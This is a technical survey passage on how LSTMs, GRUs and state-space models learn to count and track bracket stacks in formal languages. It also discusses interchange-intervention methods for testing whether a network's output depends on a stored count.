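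Both networks were trained until they made no errors on a held-out set. But Weiss and colleagues produced the incorrect strings by drawing the numbers of a's and b's independently, so the two numbers rarely differed by just one. A network could therefore classify nearly all of these strings correctly with only an approximate count.

The three-letter language was harder for both the LSTM and the GRU. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 100, then began to accept strings with an extra b, and rejected correct strings after n = 120. The GRU accepted a string with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, and rejected correct strings after n = 63.

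Weiss and colleagues also tested each network on 1,000 random strings whose block lengths differed from a common n by at most two. The common n went up to 200 for a^n b^n and up to 150 for a^n b^n c^n:

| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 100% | 87.0% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The LSTM's perfect score is consistent with its failure after n = 256 because the test strings were shorter than that. The GRU's scores are weaker than they look. If the five possible offsets from −2 to 2 were equally likely, a fifth of the test strings for a^n b^n would belong to the language, and a network that rejected every string would score 80%. The same network would score 96% on a^n b^n c^n, well above the GRU's score.

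Activation plots show a clear counting dimension in the cell state of the LSTM trained on a^n b^n when it processed a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, even though the network misclassified the string. The LSTM trained on a^n b^n c^n had two such dimensions, matching the textbook solution. In the GRU trained on a^n b^n, some dimensions may have counted within a limited range, but they became erratic after about 1,750 symbols. The GRU trained on a^n b^n c^n was even harder to interpret.

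The difference between LSTMs and GRUs is less clear across repeated training runs. For *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018), Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini trained 20 networks of each type on a^n b^n with n up to 10, and recorded the largest n that each network handled at any point during training. Two-unit LSTMs reached 19 on average and 32 at best. Two-unit GRUs averaged only 5, but the best reached 40. Peephole connections made the greatest difference. Two of the 20 peephole LSTMs were still correct past n = 100,000, when the researchers stopped testing, and the best of the other 18 reached 433.

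Plots of the best networks agree with the theory. Each a moved the peephole LSTM's cell state by about 0.4 in the same direction, and each b moved it back by the same amount. The GRU's steps became smaller with every a. To test whether the shared gate was responsible, Fun and colleagues built a GRU with separate gates for keeping old content and adding new content. It did no better than the ordinary two-unit GRU, so although separate gates make an unlimited counter possible, they don't ensure that training finds one.

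### Bracket languages with one or more counters

In a^n b^n the count rises once and falls once, but the depth of a bracket string can change direction any number of times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) call tracking this depth dynamic counting. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, they tested it on Dyck-1 and on two "Shuffle" languages, Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-6, which interleave two and six Dyck-1 strings, each with its own type of bracket. The string ([)] is not in Dyck-2, but it is in Shuffle-2 because the round brackets balance and so do the square ones. Shuffle-2 therefore needs two independent counts but no record of the order of the open brackets, and Shuffle-6 needs six counts.

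After each symbol, the networks had to predict the full set of brackets that could come next. An opening bracket is always possible, and a closing bracket is possible only if the count for its type is above zero. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. Suzgun and colleagues trained ten networks of each type on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. The median percentages of correct strings were:

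| Language | Units | LSTM | GRU | Simple network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 100 | 84.38 | 7.19 |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 99.35 | 93.12 | 2.75 |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 98.14 | 85.14 | 0.15 |

On new strings of the training length, the median GRU scored above 99.9% on Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2 and 99.81% on Shuffle-6, so its disadvantage appeared mainly on longer strings. All the test strings were valid, so the scores don't show whether a network would reject a string such as )(.

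Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell state of an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6 alongside the depth of each bracket type. Six of its eight units each closely tracked the depth of a different bracket type. A single-unit LSTM was enough for Dyck-1, and a two-unit LSTM was enough for Shuffle-2. Networks this small have little capacity for any other solution, so they are strong evidence that training can produce counters. They are weaker evidence about larger networks, which can spread a count over many units.

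### Counters in translation and text models

Some LSTMs have also developed counting units without being trained to count. Fun and colleagues recount that Shi, Knight and Yuret found in 2016 that an LSTM translating English into French tracked length in its cell state. This helps in translation because the output has to end after a suitable number of words. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues reported a unit in a character-level LSTM that tracked position within a line of text. Its value was high after a line break and fell with each character. Such a unit helps to predict the next break when lines have similar lengths.

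Fun and colleagues suggest that counting may help explain why LSTMs tended to outperform GRUs in translation. Their evidence is mainly that LSTMs do better at both counting and translation, which leaves many other explanations possible. Weiss and colleagues point to a narrower use for counting, in networks that read or write sentence structure as bracketed text. Earlier researchers had chosen LSTMs over GRUs for this work, and Weiss and colleagues think this may be because it requires tracking nesting.

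### Why learned counters drift

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the Dyck-1 experiment with single-unit networks and tested them on strings of 1,000 brackets. All ten LSTMs and all ten GRUs failed on every string. They also selected the ten best of 30 simple ReLU networks, and one of these got 4% of the strings right. On average, the first mistake came at position 917 for the LSTMs, 872 for the ReLU networks and 473 for the GRUs.

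An LSTM trained on strings of at most 50 brackets made no mistake for about the first 900 brackets. Its count may have become inaccurate earlier, because the networks only had to indicate at each step whether all the brackets had closed. An inaccurate count causes a mistake only when the true count or the network's count is near zero.

El-Naggar and colleagues then used strings with a long run of opening brackets followed by an equal run of closing ones. With runs of 500, the string balances at position 1,000, and each type of network tended to fail at a different place:

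- The LSTMs mostly failed shortly before position 1,000, because their counts fell slightly faster than they had risen.
- The ReLU networks mostly failed at position 1,000 itself, where some of the count was still left. Others failed earlier.
- The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because their downward steps were too large when the count was high.

On strings of 2,000 brackets, the LSTMs did better when the runs were short. A leaking forget gate would produce this difference. Each rise and fall of height j leaves an error of about j²(1 − f), where f is the forget gate, and a string of length L contains L/(2j) of them, so the total error is about jL(1 − f)/2, which grows with the length of the runs. Unequal but constant steps would not produce the difference, because their error depends only on the total number of brackets.

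Exact counting requires saturated gates, but El-Naggar and colleagues found saturation in only a few networks. Training on short strings barely penalizes gates that fall just short of saturation. If the forget gate is 0.9999 and each bracket changes the count by exactly 1, the error after 25 opening and 25 closing brackets is only 0.06, so training on strings of up to 50 symbols would do little to correct it. After 500 opening and 500 closing brackets, the same gate produces an error of about 24.

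Longer training did not solve the problem. LSTMs with lower validation error tended to count further, and this error explained about half of the variation in where they first failed. But validation error fell more slowly as training went on, and in a smaller trial El-Naggar and colleagues saw no benefit from training for 100 epochs instead of 30. The best network used a ReLU unit, perhaps because ReLUs don't need to saturate, but training with ReLUs was much less reliable.

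### Near misses and attempts at exact counters

The choice of incorrect strings can hide a poor counter. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained networks to classify whole strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They made the incorrect strings in three ways: at random, by editing up to a quarter of the symbols in a correct string, or by choosing near misses such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n. For comparison, they left some LSTMs at their random starting weights and trained only the final classifier. They also tested second-order networks, which multiply the input and the previous state together but, in their analysis, have no mechanism for counting. The mean accuracies on a^n b^n c^n, where guessing would give 50%, were:

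| Incorrect strings | Trained LSTM | Untrained LSTM, trained classifier | Second-order network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Edited | 90.2% | 78.6% | 97.3% |
| Near misses | 74.4% | 74.5% | 82.1% |

Training the LSTM's recurrent weights did not improve average accuracy on near misses, although the best trained LSTM reached 87.5%. High accuracy on random strings is weak evidence of a counter, since an untrained LSTM scores almost as high on them.

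In an LSTM trained on Dyck-1, Dave and colleagues saw the cell state change steadily through a run of opening brackets and then collapse at a closing bracket. Their explanation is that the classifier reads only the hidden state, so training does little to keep the count in the cell stable. Suzgun and colleagues found stable counters, which seems to contradict this result, but they gave a target after every symbol, which penalizes a lost count immediately, while Dave and colleagues gave one label per string. This difference in training may explain part of the discrepancy, but it cannot explain all of it, because the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues also classified whole strings and still classified every near miss correctly on a^n b^n.

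Another approach changes the training objective. In 2022, Lan and colleagues proposed training recurrent networks by minimum description length, which minimizes the combined length of the network's description and the data's description given the network's predictions. A weight of exactly 1 takes fewer digits to describe than 0.9987, so the method favors the exact steps that a counter needs. Ordinary training doesn't favor either weight if both predict the training strings equally well. Dave and colleagues credit this kind of objective with more stable training and better generalization on formal languages. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest restricting weights to a few discrete values or forcing the gates to saturate, which would also rule out almost-correct steps.

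### A counter task on which GRUs match LSTMs

A recent benchmark appears to remove the LSTM's advantage over the GRU. In *baseVultra* (2026), Zhang proposes a new recurrent cell and compares it with LSTMs and GRUs on seven artificial tasks, including one named Counter. Zhang trained the networks on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols. On sequences of 129 to 256 symbols, GRUs with 32 units reached an accuracy of 1.000 and LSTMs 0.999. With 16 units, GRUs reached 0.761 and LSTMs 0.691.

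Zhang does not formally define the Counter task, but the list of abilities that the seven tasks cover has "modular counting" in the corresponding position. Counting modulo 5, for instance, runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and then returns to 0. A finite-state machine can do this at any length, and so can a saturated GRU. If Counter is a modular counting task, success on it does not require the growing count that separates the two architectures in theory, so the result does not test that separation.

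A GRU can do as well as an LSTM or better when the count wraps around or stays small, as the best two-unit GRU of Fun and colleagues did. LSTMs are therefore not better at every task that involves counting. Their advantage appears when the count has to go well beyond the training range. Experiments by Weiss, Suzgun and El-Naggar all show this advantage, although its size varies with the task and the training method.

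### Tracking a count and using it

Most of the evidence for counters inside these networks comes from plots in which a unit's value follows a count. The networks' errors add some support, because they occur where a drifting counter would produce them. Neither the plots nor the errors show which unit the output depends on. A unit can follow a count because it receives a copy from elsewhere, or because its value happens to change with every symbol. Suzgun and colleagues found units that counted the length of the input, although the bracket tasks don't require it. In the LSTM that Grant and colleagues studied, copying the two units that followed the count usually failed to change the output as expected. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the single-unit LSTM for Dyck-1, because it has no other unit that could keep the count.

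## Moving a count from one run to another

An interchange intervention can test whether a network's output depends on a stored count. If it does, a network with four tokens left to produce should stop after two when it receives the count from a run with two left. Grant, Goodman and McClelland ran this test on LSTMs and GRUs that had learned to match one quantity to another.

### One task and two programs

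The network reads a start marker, then between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, then a trigger token. It must then produce the same number of response tokens, followed by an end token. No token stands for a number. Grant and colleagues left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to check that the networks could generalize, and analyzed only networks that got more than 99% of sequences right. Most of these networks had 128-dimensional states.

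In one version of the task, there are three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token. In another version, a single token serves as both. The input then looks the same before and after the trigger, so only the state can indicate whether the next token should raise or lower the count.

Two simple programs solve either version. The up-down program keeps one count, which rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response, and stops when the count returns to 0. It also keeps a phase variable, which records whether the trigger has appeared. The two-count program counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the totals are equal. Both programs give the same output on every ordinary sequence, but they predict different results after a swap:

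- The base run has seen three demonstration tokens and produced one response, so two responses remain.
- The source run has seen five and produced two, so three remain.
- Copying the up-down count into the base run should lead to three more responses.
- Copying the demonstration count should lead to four more, because the base run would then have five demonstrations and one response.

Grant and colleagues trained a separate DAS map for each variable on 10,000 such swaps and tested it on 1,000 new ones. A test swap counted as a success only if the network produced every remaining response and the end token correctly. For LSTMs, the map covered both the hidden state and the cell state, which can hold an exact count.

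DAS, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it, uses a rotation, which keeps all axes at right angles. Grant and colleagues also tried a more flexible version that allows any invertible linear map, so that the axes can meet at other angles. The percentages of successful swaps were:

| Network | Map | Variable | Different tokens | Identical tokens |
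|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Rotation | Up-down count | 94.6 | 37.0 |
| GRU | Rotation | Demonstration count | 48.1 | 25.0 |
| GRU | Linear | Up-down count | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| GRU | Linear | Demonstration count | 91.7 | 97.4 |
| LSTM | Rotation | Up-down count | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| LSTM | Rotation | Demonstration count | 54.2 | 86.0 |
| LSTM | Linear | Up-down count | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| LSTM | Linear | Demonstration count | 98.5 | 98.5 |

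With different tokens, a rotation moves the up-down count almost every time but the demonstration count only about half the time. This is good evidence that both LSTMs and GRUs count up and then down. With identical tokens, the rotation still works on LSTMs but mostly fails on GRUs, while a linear map works on both.

The rotation does not work on every network. When Grant and colleagues ran the same search on small transformers that solved the task, the count moved in only 11 to 13% of cases. These transformers recalculate the quantity from the earlier tokens at every step, so they have no running count to swap. Even replacing a transformer's whole state at one position, after its first layer, left the output unchanged in 96.4% of cases.

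### Why the angle between two variables matters

A rotation can separate two variables cleanly only if the network stores them at right angles. Suppose a two-dimensional state holds the count along one axis and the phase along another that leans toward it:

```
h = count × (1, 0) + phase × (3, 4)
```

The phase is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it. Suppose the base run has a count of 2 after the trigger, which gives (5, 4). The source run has a count of 6 before the trigger, which gives (6, 0). Moving only the count from the source run to the base run should produce a count of 6 after the trigger, or (9, 4).

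No rotation gets both the count and the phase right. One rotation swaps the first coordinate, which lies along the count's axis, and gives (6, 4), with the correct phase but a count of 3. Another swaps along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the phase axis, and gives (7.56, 2.08), with the correct count of 6 but a phase of 0.52, about halfway between the two valid values.

A linear map can use different formulas for the two variables. In this example, a state (x, y) has count x − 0.75y and phase 0.25y. The map turns the base into (2, 1) and the source into (6, 0). Replacing the base's count with the source's gives (6, 1), and undoing the map gives the state (9, 4), as required.

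Grant and colleagues found that rotations worked better on GRUs with larger states. They suggest that two variables are more likely to be at right angles when there are more dimensions. Random directions do get closer to right angles as dimensions are added. The typical cosine of the angle between two of them is about 0.22 in 20 dimensions and 0.09 in 128.

A slanted phase axis may not fully explain the results for GRUs with identical tokens. The swaps in the table exchanged 16 or 64 coordinates, whichever worked better. When Grant and colleagues restricted the linear map to one coordinate, it still moved the count in 94.4% of cases in GRUs with different tokens, but in only 68% with identical ones. For LSTMs, the figures were 92.4% and 86.4%, respectively. The count in a GRU therefore lies close to a single line when the tokens differ, but not when they are identical.

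Plots of the states along the two directions in which they vary most show a similar difference. In a GRU with different tokens, the state moved along a line during the demonstration, jumped sideways at the trigger and returned along a parallel line. In a GRU with identical tokens, the trigger sent the state back to the start of a parallel line, and the state then moved in the same direction as before, at a rate that depended on the quantity. Grant and colleagues therefore do not conclude that this GRU has separate count and phase variables, even though a linear map can recover and change both.

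### Swapping the two most count-like neurons

The simplest swap copies the units whose activity follows the count. In the 20-unit LSTM mentioned earlier, copying two such units gave the expected output in only 39.9% of cases, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as stopping one token early. In an LSTM of the same size, a linear map that combined many units into a single coordinate moved the count in 82.6% of cases.

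When a count is spread over several units, copying a few of them into another run may move only part of the count, even if each unit correlates closely with it. Suppose ten units each hold the exact count and the rest of the network uses their average. Copying two of them from a run with a count of 12 into a run with a count of 2 gives an average of (2 × 12 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 4, only a fifth of the way from 2 to 12.

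If every unit behaved like this, the count would always move part of the way, and the errors would be regular. But when Grant and colleagues projected the recovered variables back onto the original units, many units contributed to both count and phase. Copying such a unit changes some of both, and the next recurrent update mixes the copied values with the old values in the other units. That could produce the irregular errors they saw.

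### Graded errors

Rotation swaps usually worked in a 128-dimensional GRU, but accuracy declined gradually as the numbers got larger and as the difference between the base and source counts increased.

An imperfect swap would produce the effect of distance. Suppose it moves the count 95% of the way from the base value to the source value. A swap from 2 to 6 then reaches 5.8, which is still closest to 6. A swap from 2 to 18 reaches 17.2, which is closest to 17, so the network stops one token early.

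The effect of size may come partly from the GRU's bounded state. If the steps shrink as the count grows, a disturbance that is harmless at 3 can cover the whole gap between 18 and 19. Grant and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that another cause is the greater frequency of small numbers in training, since a network that counts to 15 passes through every smaller number. The swaps used to train the DAS map had the same imbalance. People also make more errors when they compare large numbers, but they do better when the two numbers are far apart, which was not true of these swaps.

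The codes also differ between networks. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learned a rotation and a scaling factor for each of two separately trained GRUs, so that part of one network's state could replace the corresponding part of the other's. Between GRUs trained on the same task, as few as four coordinates were enough to transfer the behavior. Grant also trained GRUs to produce the quantity modulo 4 or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Each of these GRUs had a number variable that could be moved between its own runs but transferred less well to GRUs trained on the original task.

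### Can a swap identify the program?

The flexible map that works for the GRUs with identical tokens creates a new problem, because it also fits the two-count program. In the table, linear maps move the demonstration count in more than 90% of cases for every network. Grant and colleagues point out that the two programs are linearly related, since the up-down count is the number of demonstrations minus the number of responses.

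The earlier example shows how a network can appear to follow both programs. Suppose its state holds the number of responses remaining and the number already produced, on perpendicular axes. The base is (2, 1) and the source is (3, 2). A linear map can replace the first coordinate with the sum of the two, which is the number of demonstrations, giving (3, 1) and (5, 2). Replacing the base's 3 with the source's 5 gives (5, 1), and undoing the map gives (4, 1). The network then produces four more responses, as it would under the two-count program, although it has no separate axis for demonstrations. A rotation cannot do this because the directions for the sum and for the responses produced meet at 45 degrees.

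The high accuracy of such swaps implies that the networks keep some trace of a second quantity besides the number of responses remaining. A run with three demonstrations and one response has two responses remaining, and so does a run with five demonstrations and three responses. Copying the demonstration count from each should have different effects, but it couldn't if the two states were identical. The accuracy does not establish that the networks use this second quantity to decide when to stop.

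This ambiguity also arises outside counting. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different algorithms passed tests of this kind on the same network.

Grant and colleagues accept that a linear map gives weaker evidence than a rotation about which program a network has learned, but they argue that linear maps still cannot fit every program. They tested a program that moves along an interval from 0 to 20. It advances by 1 for each demonstration token, so four tokens take it to 4. At the trigger, it returns to 0 and changes its step to 20/4 = 5, so it reaches 20 after four responses. A linear map fitted this program in 72.2% of cases in a GRU with different tokens and 89.4% in one with identical tokens, compared with an average of 99.1% for the up-down count.

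This reply shows that success is not guaranteed, but 89.4% is high for a program meant as a negative example. With a rotation as the map, the interval program reached 58.1% in the GRU with identical tokens, above the 37.0% average for the up-down count. So which program seems to fit that kind of GRU better depends on the map.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, raise a different objection. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A map can choose an axis halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping values along that axis between two sentences lets the gender of one subject change the other sentence's verb from "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. They found similar false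 connections in trained language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

A recurrent network that has to stop on its own must have something in its state that determines when to stop, because it has no other memory. The objection therefore casts little doubt on whether these networks contain a count, but more on whether they normally use the direction that DAS finds.

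A swap can also produce a state that never occurs in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is common with several methods, including DAS. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later computations. But they construct a small network in which an edit gives the expected output only by activating a unit that is inactive in every ordinary run, so the output comes from a mechanism the network does not normally use.

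### Removing one copy from the output

In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) changed a count without looking for a subspace that holds it. Simple tanh networks with 128 units read eight symbols and an instruction to repeat them two, three or four times, then had to output the repetitions followed by an end token. They received no further input during the output, so their state alone had to determine when they stopped.

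States with the same number of copies left were close together, whatever the original instruction. After finishing two of four copies, a network was in nearly the same state as after finishing one of three. On average, the distance between such states was about a sixth of the distance between states that differed by one in the number of copies left.

Dräger then learned an affine change, which is a linear map plus a constant, that takes a state to the one with one copy fewer remaining:

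```
h_new = h + d + M(h - m)
```

Here m is the average state before the change, d is the average difference between the two states, and M is a learned matrix that adjusts the change to the particular state. Dräger applied this change to new sequences at the boundary between two copies and let the unchanged network continue. In 94.4% of cases, the network stopped exactly one copy early and got every symbol right. Adding an average change without the adjustment by M worked in 72.8% of cases.

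Most of the edit is therefore the same for every sequence, like a counter's fixed step, but some of it depends on the stored symbols. When Dräger trained the map on target states shuffled between sequences, no output was completely correct.

The edit acts on the whole state, so it does not isolate the count as a separate variable. As Dräger acknowledges, the experiment also cannot distinguish a count of copies and a position within the copy from a single countdown of steps. Every sequence has eight symbols, so a network that has two copies left, including the current one, and has already produced three symbols of the current copy has 2 × 8 − 3 = 13 steps left.

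### A count stored as an angle

Dräger also trained linear state-space models on the same task, and these timed their output differently. Each model's state consists of 64 planes. At each step, the model rotates the vector in each plane by a fixed angle, which can differ between planes, and scales it by a fixed factor.

To see how this can time an event, suppose one clock hand turns 30 degrees per step and another turns 35. If the faster hand starts 80 degrees behind, it catches up after 16 steps, the length of two copies. Starting 120 degrees behind, it takes 24 steps, or three copies, and starting 160 degrees behind, it takes 32 steps, or four copies. The hands never change length, but their vector sum is short when they point in nearly opposite directions and long when they align, so a readout of the sum can detect when the faster hand catches up.

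In the trained models, the planes' contributions to the end token similarly canceled during copying and reinforced each other near the stopping point. To test whether the timing depended on the angles, Dräger took the part of the state that differed between two repeat counts and rotated it by a separate random angle in each plane, keeping its length in every plane the same. The models still copied at least 99.9% of symbols correctly but stopped at the right step in only 1.5 to 4.7% of cases.

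Rotating all planes by the same angle preserved their relative angles, and 27 to 32% of outputs still stopped correctly. The relative angles are therefore necessary but not sufficient. The overall orientation also matters because the readout uses fixed directions.

Even so, Dräger could set the stopping time by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the first output state. The model then produced one to five copies, with the whole output correct in 91 to 97% of cases, but failed at six. Training had included only two to four copies. The edit can work because the model is linear, so the added vector rotates with the rest of the state and affects every later step. A researcher who tested only this edit might conclude that the count was stored as a magnitude along that vector's direction.

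For some counts, a linear network needs rotation. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can count modulo m, for any m that is not a power of two, only if its combined updates include a rotation in some plane. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) gives a minimal example for counting modulo 3, in which each 1 turns an arrow of length 1 by 120 degrees:

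| Count modulo 3 | State |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 2 | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Copying only the first coordinate from count 1 into count 0 gives (−0.5, 0), which is equally far from counts 1 and 2. Copying both coordinates moves the count correctly. A swap can therefore move an angle if it includes the whole plane and the plane holds nothing else that should stay unchanged.

Counts can also follow more complicated curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer, tracks the number of characters in a line of text. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but the average states for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions. Replacing the content of those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. A variable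 that a linear probe recovers well can therefore span several dimensions.

### When a swap misses a count

For a count on its own line, it is possible to state exactly when a swap can work. Write the state as

```
h = n u + r
```

where n is the count, u is its direction and r is everything else that the network uses. Let R be the subspace that contains all differences between possible values of r. A linear map can move n without changing anything else if u lies outside R. A rotation can do so only if u is at right angles to R. In the example with the slanted phase axis, R is the line through (3, 4). The count's direction lies outside that line but not at right angles to it, so the linear map works and the rotation fails.

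For a count on a curve or a circle, the same conditions apply to every direction the curve spans. A swap that omits some of these directions moves the count only partly, as with the two LSTM neurons or one coordinate of the modulo 3 code. If the count's directions lie inside R, no linear map can move the count alone in every case. Small GRUs have this overlap when they store many tokens in the same directions at different scales.

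A swap can fail because the copying itself disrupts the model, even when the count is present and separate from other variables. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) describes attempts to move a repetition count along one direction in text-to-speech models. In one model, copying from a run with the same count, which should have changed nothing, shifted the output by a median of 0.246. Copying from a run with a different count shifted it by 0.217. The swap disrupted the model whichever count was copied, so its failure gave no information about how the model stored the count.

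## Stack depth and stack contents

The word "stack" can refer to two variables, depth and contents. The depth is the number of open brackets, which is all a network needs to track for Dyck-1. The contents are the open brackets in order. Dyck-2 requires them because ([ and [( have the same depth but need a different closing bracket next.

A separate counter for each bracket type is enough for Shuffle-2 but does not solve this problem, because both strings have one open bracket of each type.

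### A stack in the digits of one number

A single number can hold the contents as well as the depth. In the classic proof that recurrent networks can run any program, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, store a stack of two symbols as a fraction q between 0 and 1. An empty stack is 0. With ( and [ as the two symbols, the operations are:

```
push (     q/4 + 1/4
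push [     q/4 + 3/4
top        clamp(4q - 2)        0 means (, 1 means [
pop        4q - 2·top - 1
```

Here clamp turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. Two pushes and a pop take the state through these values:

```
symbol            (        [         ]
q        0        0.25     0.8125    0.25
top      none     (        [         (
```

Pushing [ changes the state from 0.25 to 0.25/4 + 0.75 = 0.8125. The top of the stack then reads as clamp(1.25) = 1, which means [, and popping it restores the earlier state, 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25. The string ([ ends at 0.8125, while [( ends at 0.4375. In base 4, these states are 0.31 and 0.13, so the digits list the open brackets from newest to oldest, with 3 for [ and 1 for (.

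The code uses only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves gaps between the possible values. Every stack with ( on top has a value between 0.25 and 0.5, and every stack with [ on top has a value between 0.75 and 1, so one unit can easily distinguish them. With binary digits, the two ranges would meet at 0.5, and reading the top symbol would require an infinitely steep function.

Each push divides all the older items by 4, so the item k places from the top contributes only 1/4^k or 3/4^k. Ten places down, replacing ( with [ changes q by about two millionths. Each item takes up two binary digits, which is why Weiss and colleagues give a limit of about 15 pushes for 32 bits. The exact limit is a little lower because the standard 32-bit floating-point format keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so pushing a thirteenth ( onto twelve others leaves q unchanged.

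Popping is also fragile because it multiplies any error in q by 4. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four pops, more than the gap between the two ranges. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) builds working networks of this kind without training them. One version uses base 40 and 64-bit numbers, which start with a rounding error of about 2^−53. That error exceeds 1 after ten pops, so Bates counts only nine pops as reliable.

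This code does not suit an LSTM. A forget gate of 0.25 could divide the cell by 4 in a push, although such a gate is far from saturated. Gates can only shrink the cell, however, so the multiplication by 4 in a pop would have to go through the recurrent weights and a tanh.

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a hand-built Dyck-2 network that stores its stack as a whole number. Each push multiplies the memory by 3 and adds 2 for a round bracket or 1 for a square one, so ([ becomes 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 and [( becomes 3 × 1 + 2 = 5. The paper's training method failed to find this network. The search proceeds by small improvements, and it may have gotten stuck because a stack only works when it is complete.

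The newest item has the largest multiplier in the fraction, but the oldest item has the largest in the whole number, as it does in the sums that small GRUs use to store a sequence.

### A separate slot for each level

The precision a fraction needs depends on how deeply the brackets nest, not on the string's length. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) adapted the fractional stack to a network that takes one step per symbol. They observed that fixed precision is then enough for strings of any length if the depth is limited.

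With such a limit, a network does not need fractions. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) study Dyck-(k, m), which has k bracket types and allows at most m open brackets at once. They consider a limit realistic for language because sentences rarely embed clauses more than three levels deep.

Their LSTM divides its cell state into m slots, with the oldest open bracket in the first slot. In the simplest version, each slot has k units, one for each bracket type. The gates then work as follows:

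- At an opening bracket, the candidate contains the new symbol for every slot, but the input gate opens only at the first empty one. The forget gate stays at 1 everywhere, so the older brackets remain.
- At a closing bracket, the forget gate falls to 0 at the top slot, which erases the newest bracket. The input gate stays closed.
- The output gate passes only the top slot to the hidden state. From there the network can read which closing bracket may come next, and the gates can locate the next empty slot.

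Every gate is fully open or fully closed, so this LSTM stores the oldest bracket at the same magnitude as the newest. A simple recurrent network needs twice as many units because it computes both a pushed and a popped copy of the stack at every step. The input symbol then zeroes out the wrong copy.

When there are many bracket types, a binary code makes the slots shorter. With plain binary patterns, a linear readout that responds to the 1 in 01 would also respond to 11. Hewitt and colleagues therefore store each pattern together with its inverse, so 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. In this two-bit example, the dot product of a code with itself is 2, and with any other code it is at most 1.

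An LSTM then needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, where the brackets mean rounding up. For k = 100,000 types and a depth of m = 3, that is 150 units. A general method for converting finite-state machines into recurrent networks would need about 10^20.

No recurrent network can improve on this by more than a constant factor. At full depth it has to distinguish k^m stacks, and d units with p bits each have only 2^(dp) states, so d must be at least m log₂(k) / p. For Dyck-2 with a depth of at most 10, the fraction stores the stack in 20 binary digits of one number, while the slots store it in 20 units with two values each.

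### Depth as an index

A network can also handle nested brackets without keeping a stack. Sarrof and colleagues prove that a two-layer state-space model can do this for any bounded depth, with a number of units that grows at the same rate as Hewitt's. The first layer counts the depth. The second keeps the last bracket opened at each level, and the current depth determines which entry matters.

The model never has to erase anything. When a bracket closes, the depth falls and its entry becomes irrelevant, until another bracket opens at that level and overwrites it. The string `([](` shows how this differs from the other two codes. A dot marks an empty slot:

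| Symbol read | Depth | Fraction | Slots | Last opened at levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 0.25 | `( ·` | `( ·` |
| `[` | 2 | 0.8125 | `( [` | `( [` |
| `]` | 1 | 0.25 | `( ·` | `( [` |
| `(` | 2 | 0.3125 | `( (` | `( (` |

In the third row, the slots no longer hold the closed square bracket, but the last column still does. A wrong count also has a different effect in this design, because the model would look up the wrong level even if it had stored every bracket correctly.

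Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on strings of up to 700 symbols with eight bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. A two-layer model was almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols. They leave open whether trained models use the method in their proof. One way to find out would be to test whether the state still contains a bracket after it has been closed.

### LSTMs trained on Dyck-2

Suzgun and colleagues found that LSTMs that could count still failed at Dyck-2. They compared Dyck-2 with Shuffle-2, using strings from the same Dyck-2 grammar and networks with four units for both, so the tasks differed only in which closing brackets counted as correct. On new strings of the training length, up to 50 symbols, the median LSTM got 100% of strings right with Shuffle-2 targets and 31.29% with Dyck-2 targets. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the median Dyck-2 score was 0.20%.

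The median GRU got 25.08% of strings right at the training length, and no network of any type reached 50%. The median LSTM got 35.82% of its training strings right, so these networks had not learned a working stack even for strings of the training length. Suzgun and colleagues thought plots of one LSTM's cell state looked like an unsuccessful attempt at a complicated form of counting.

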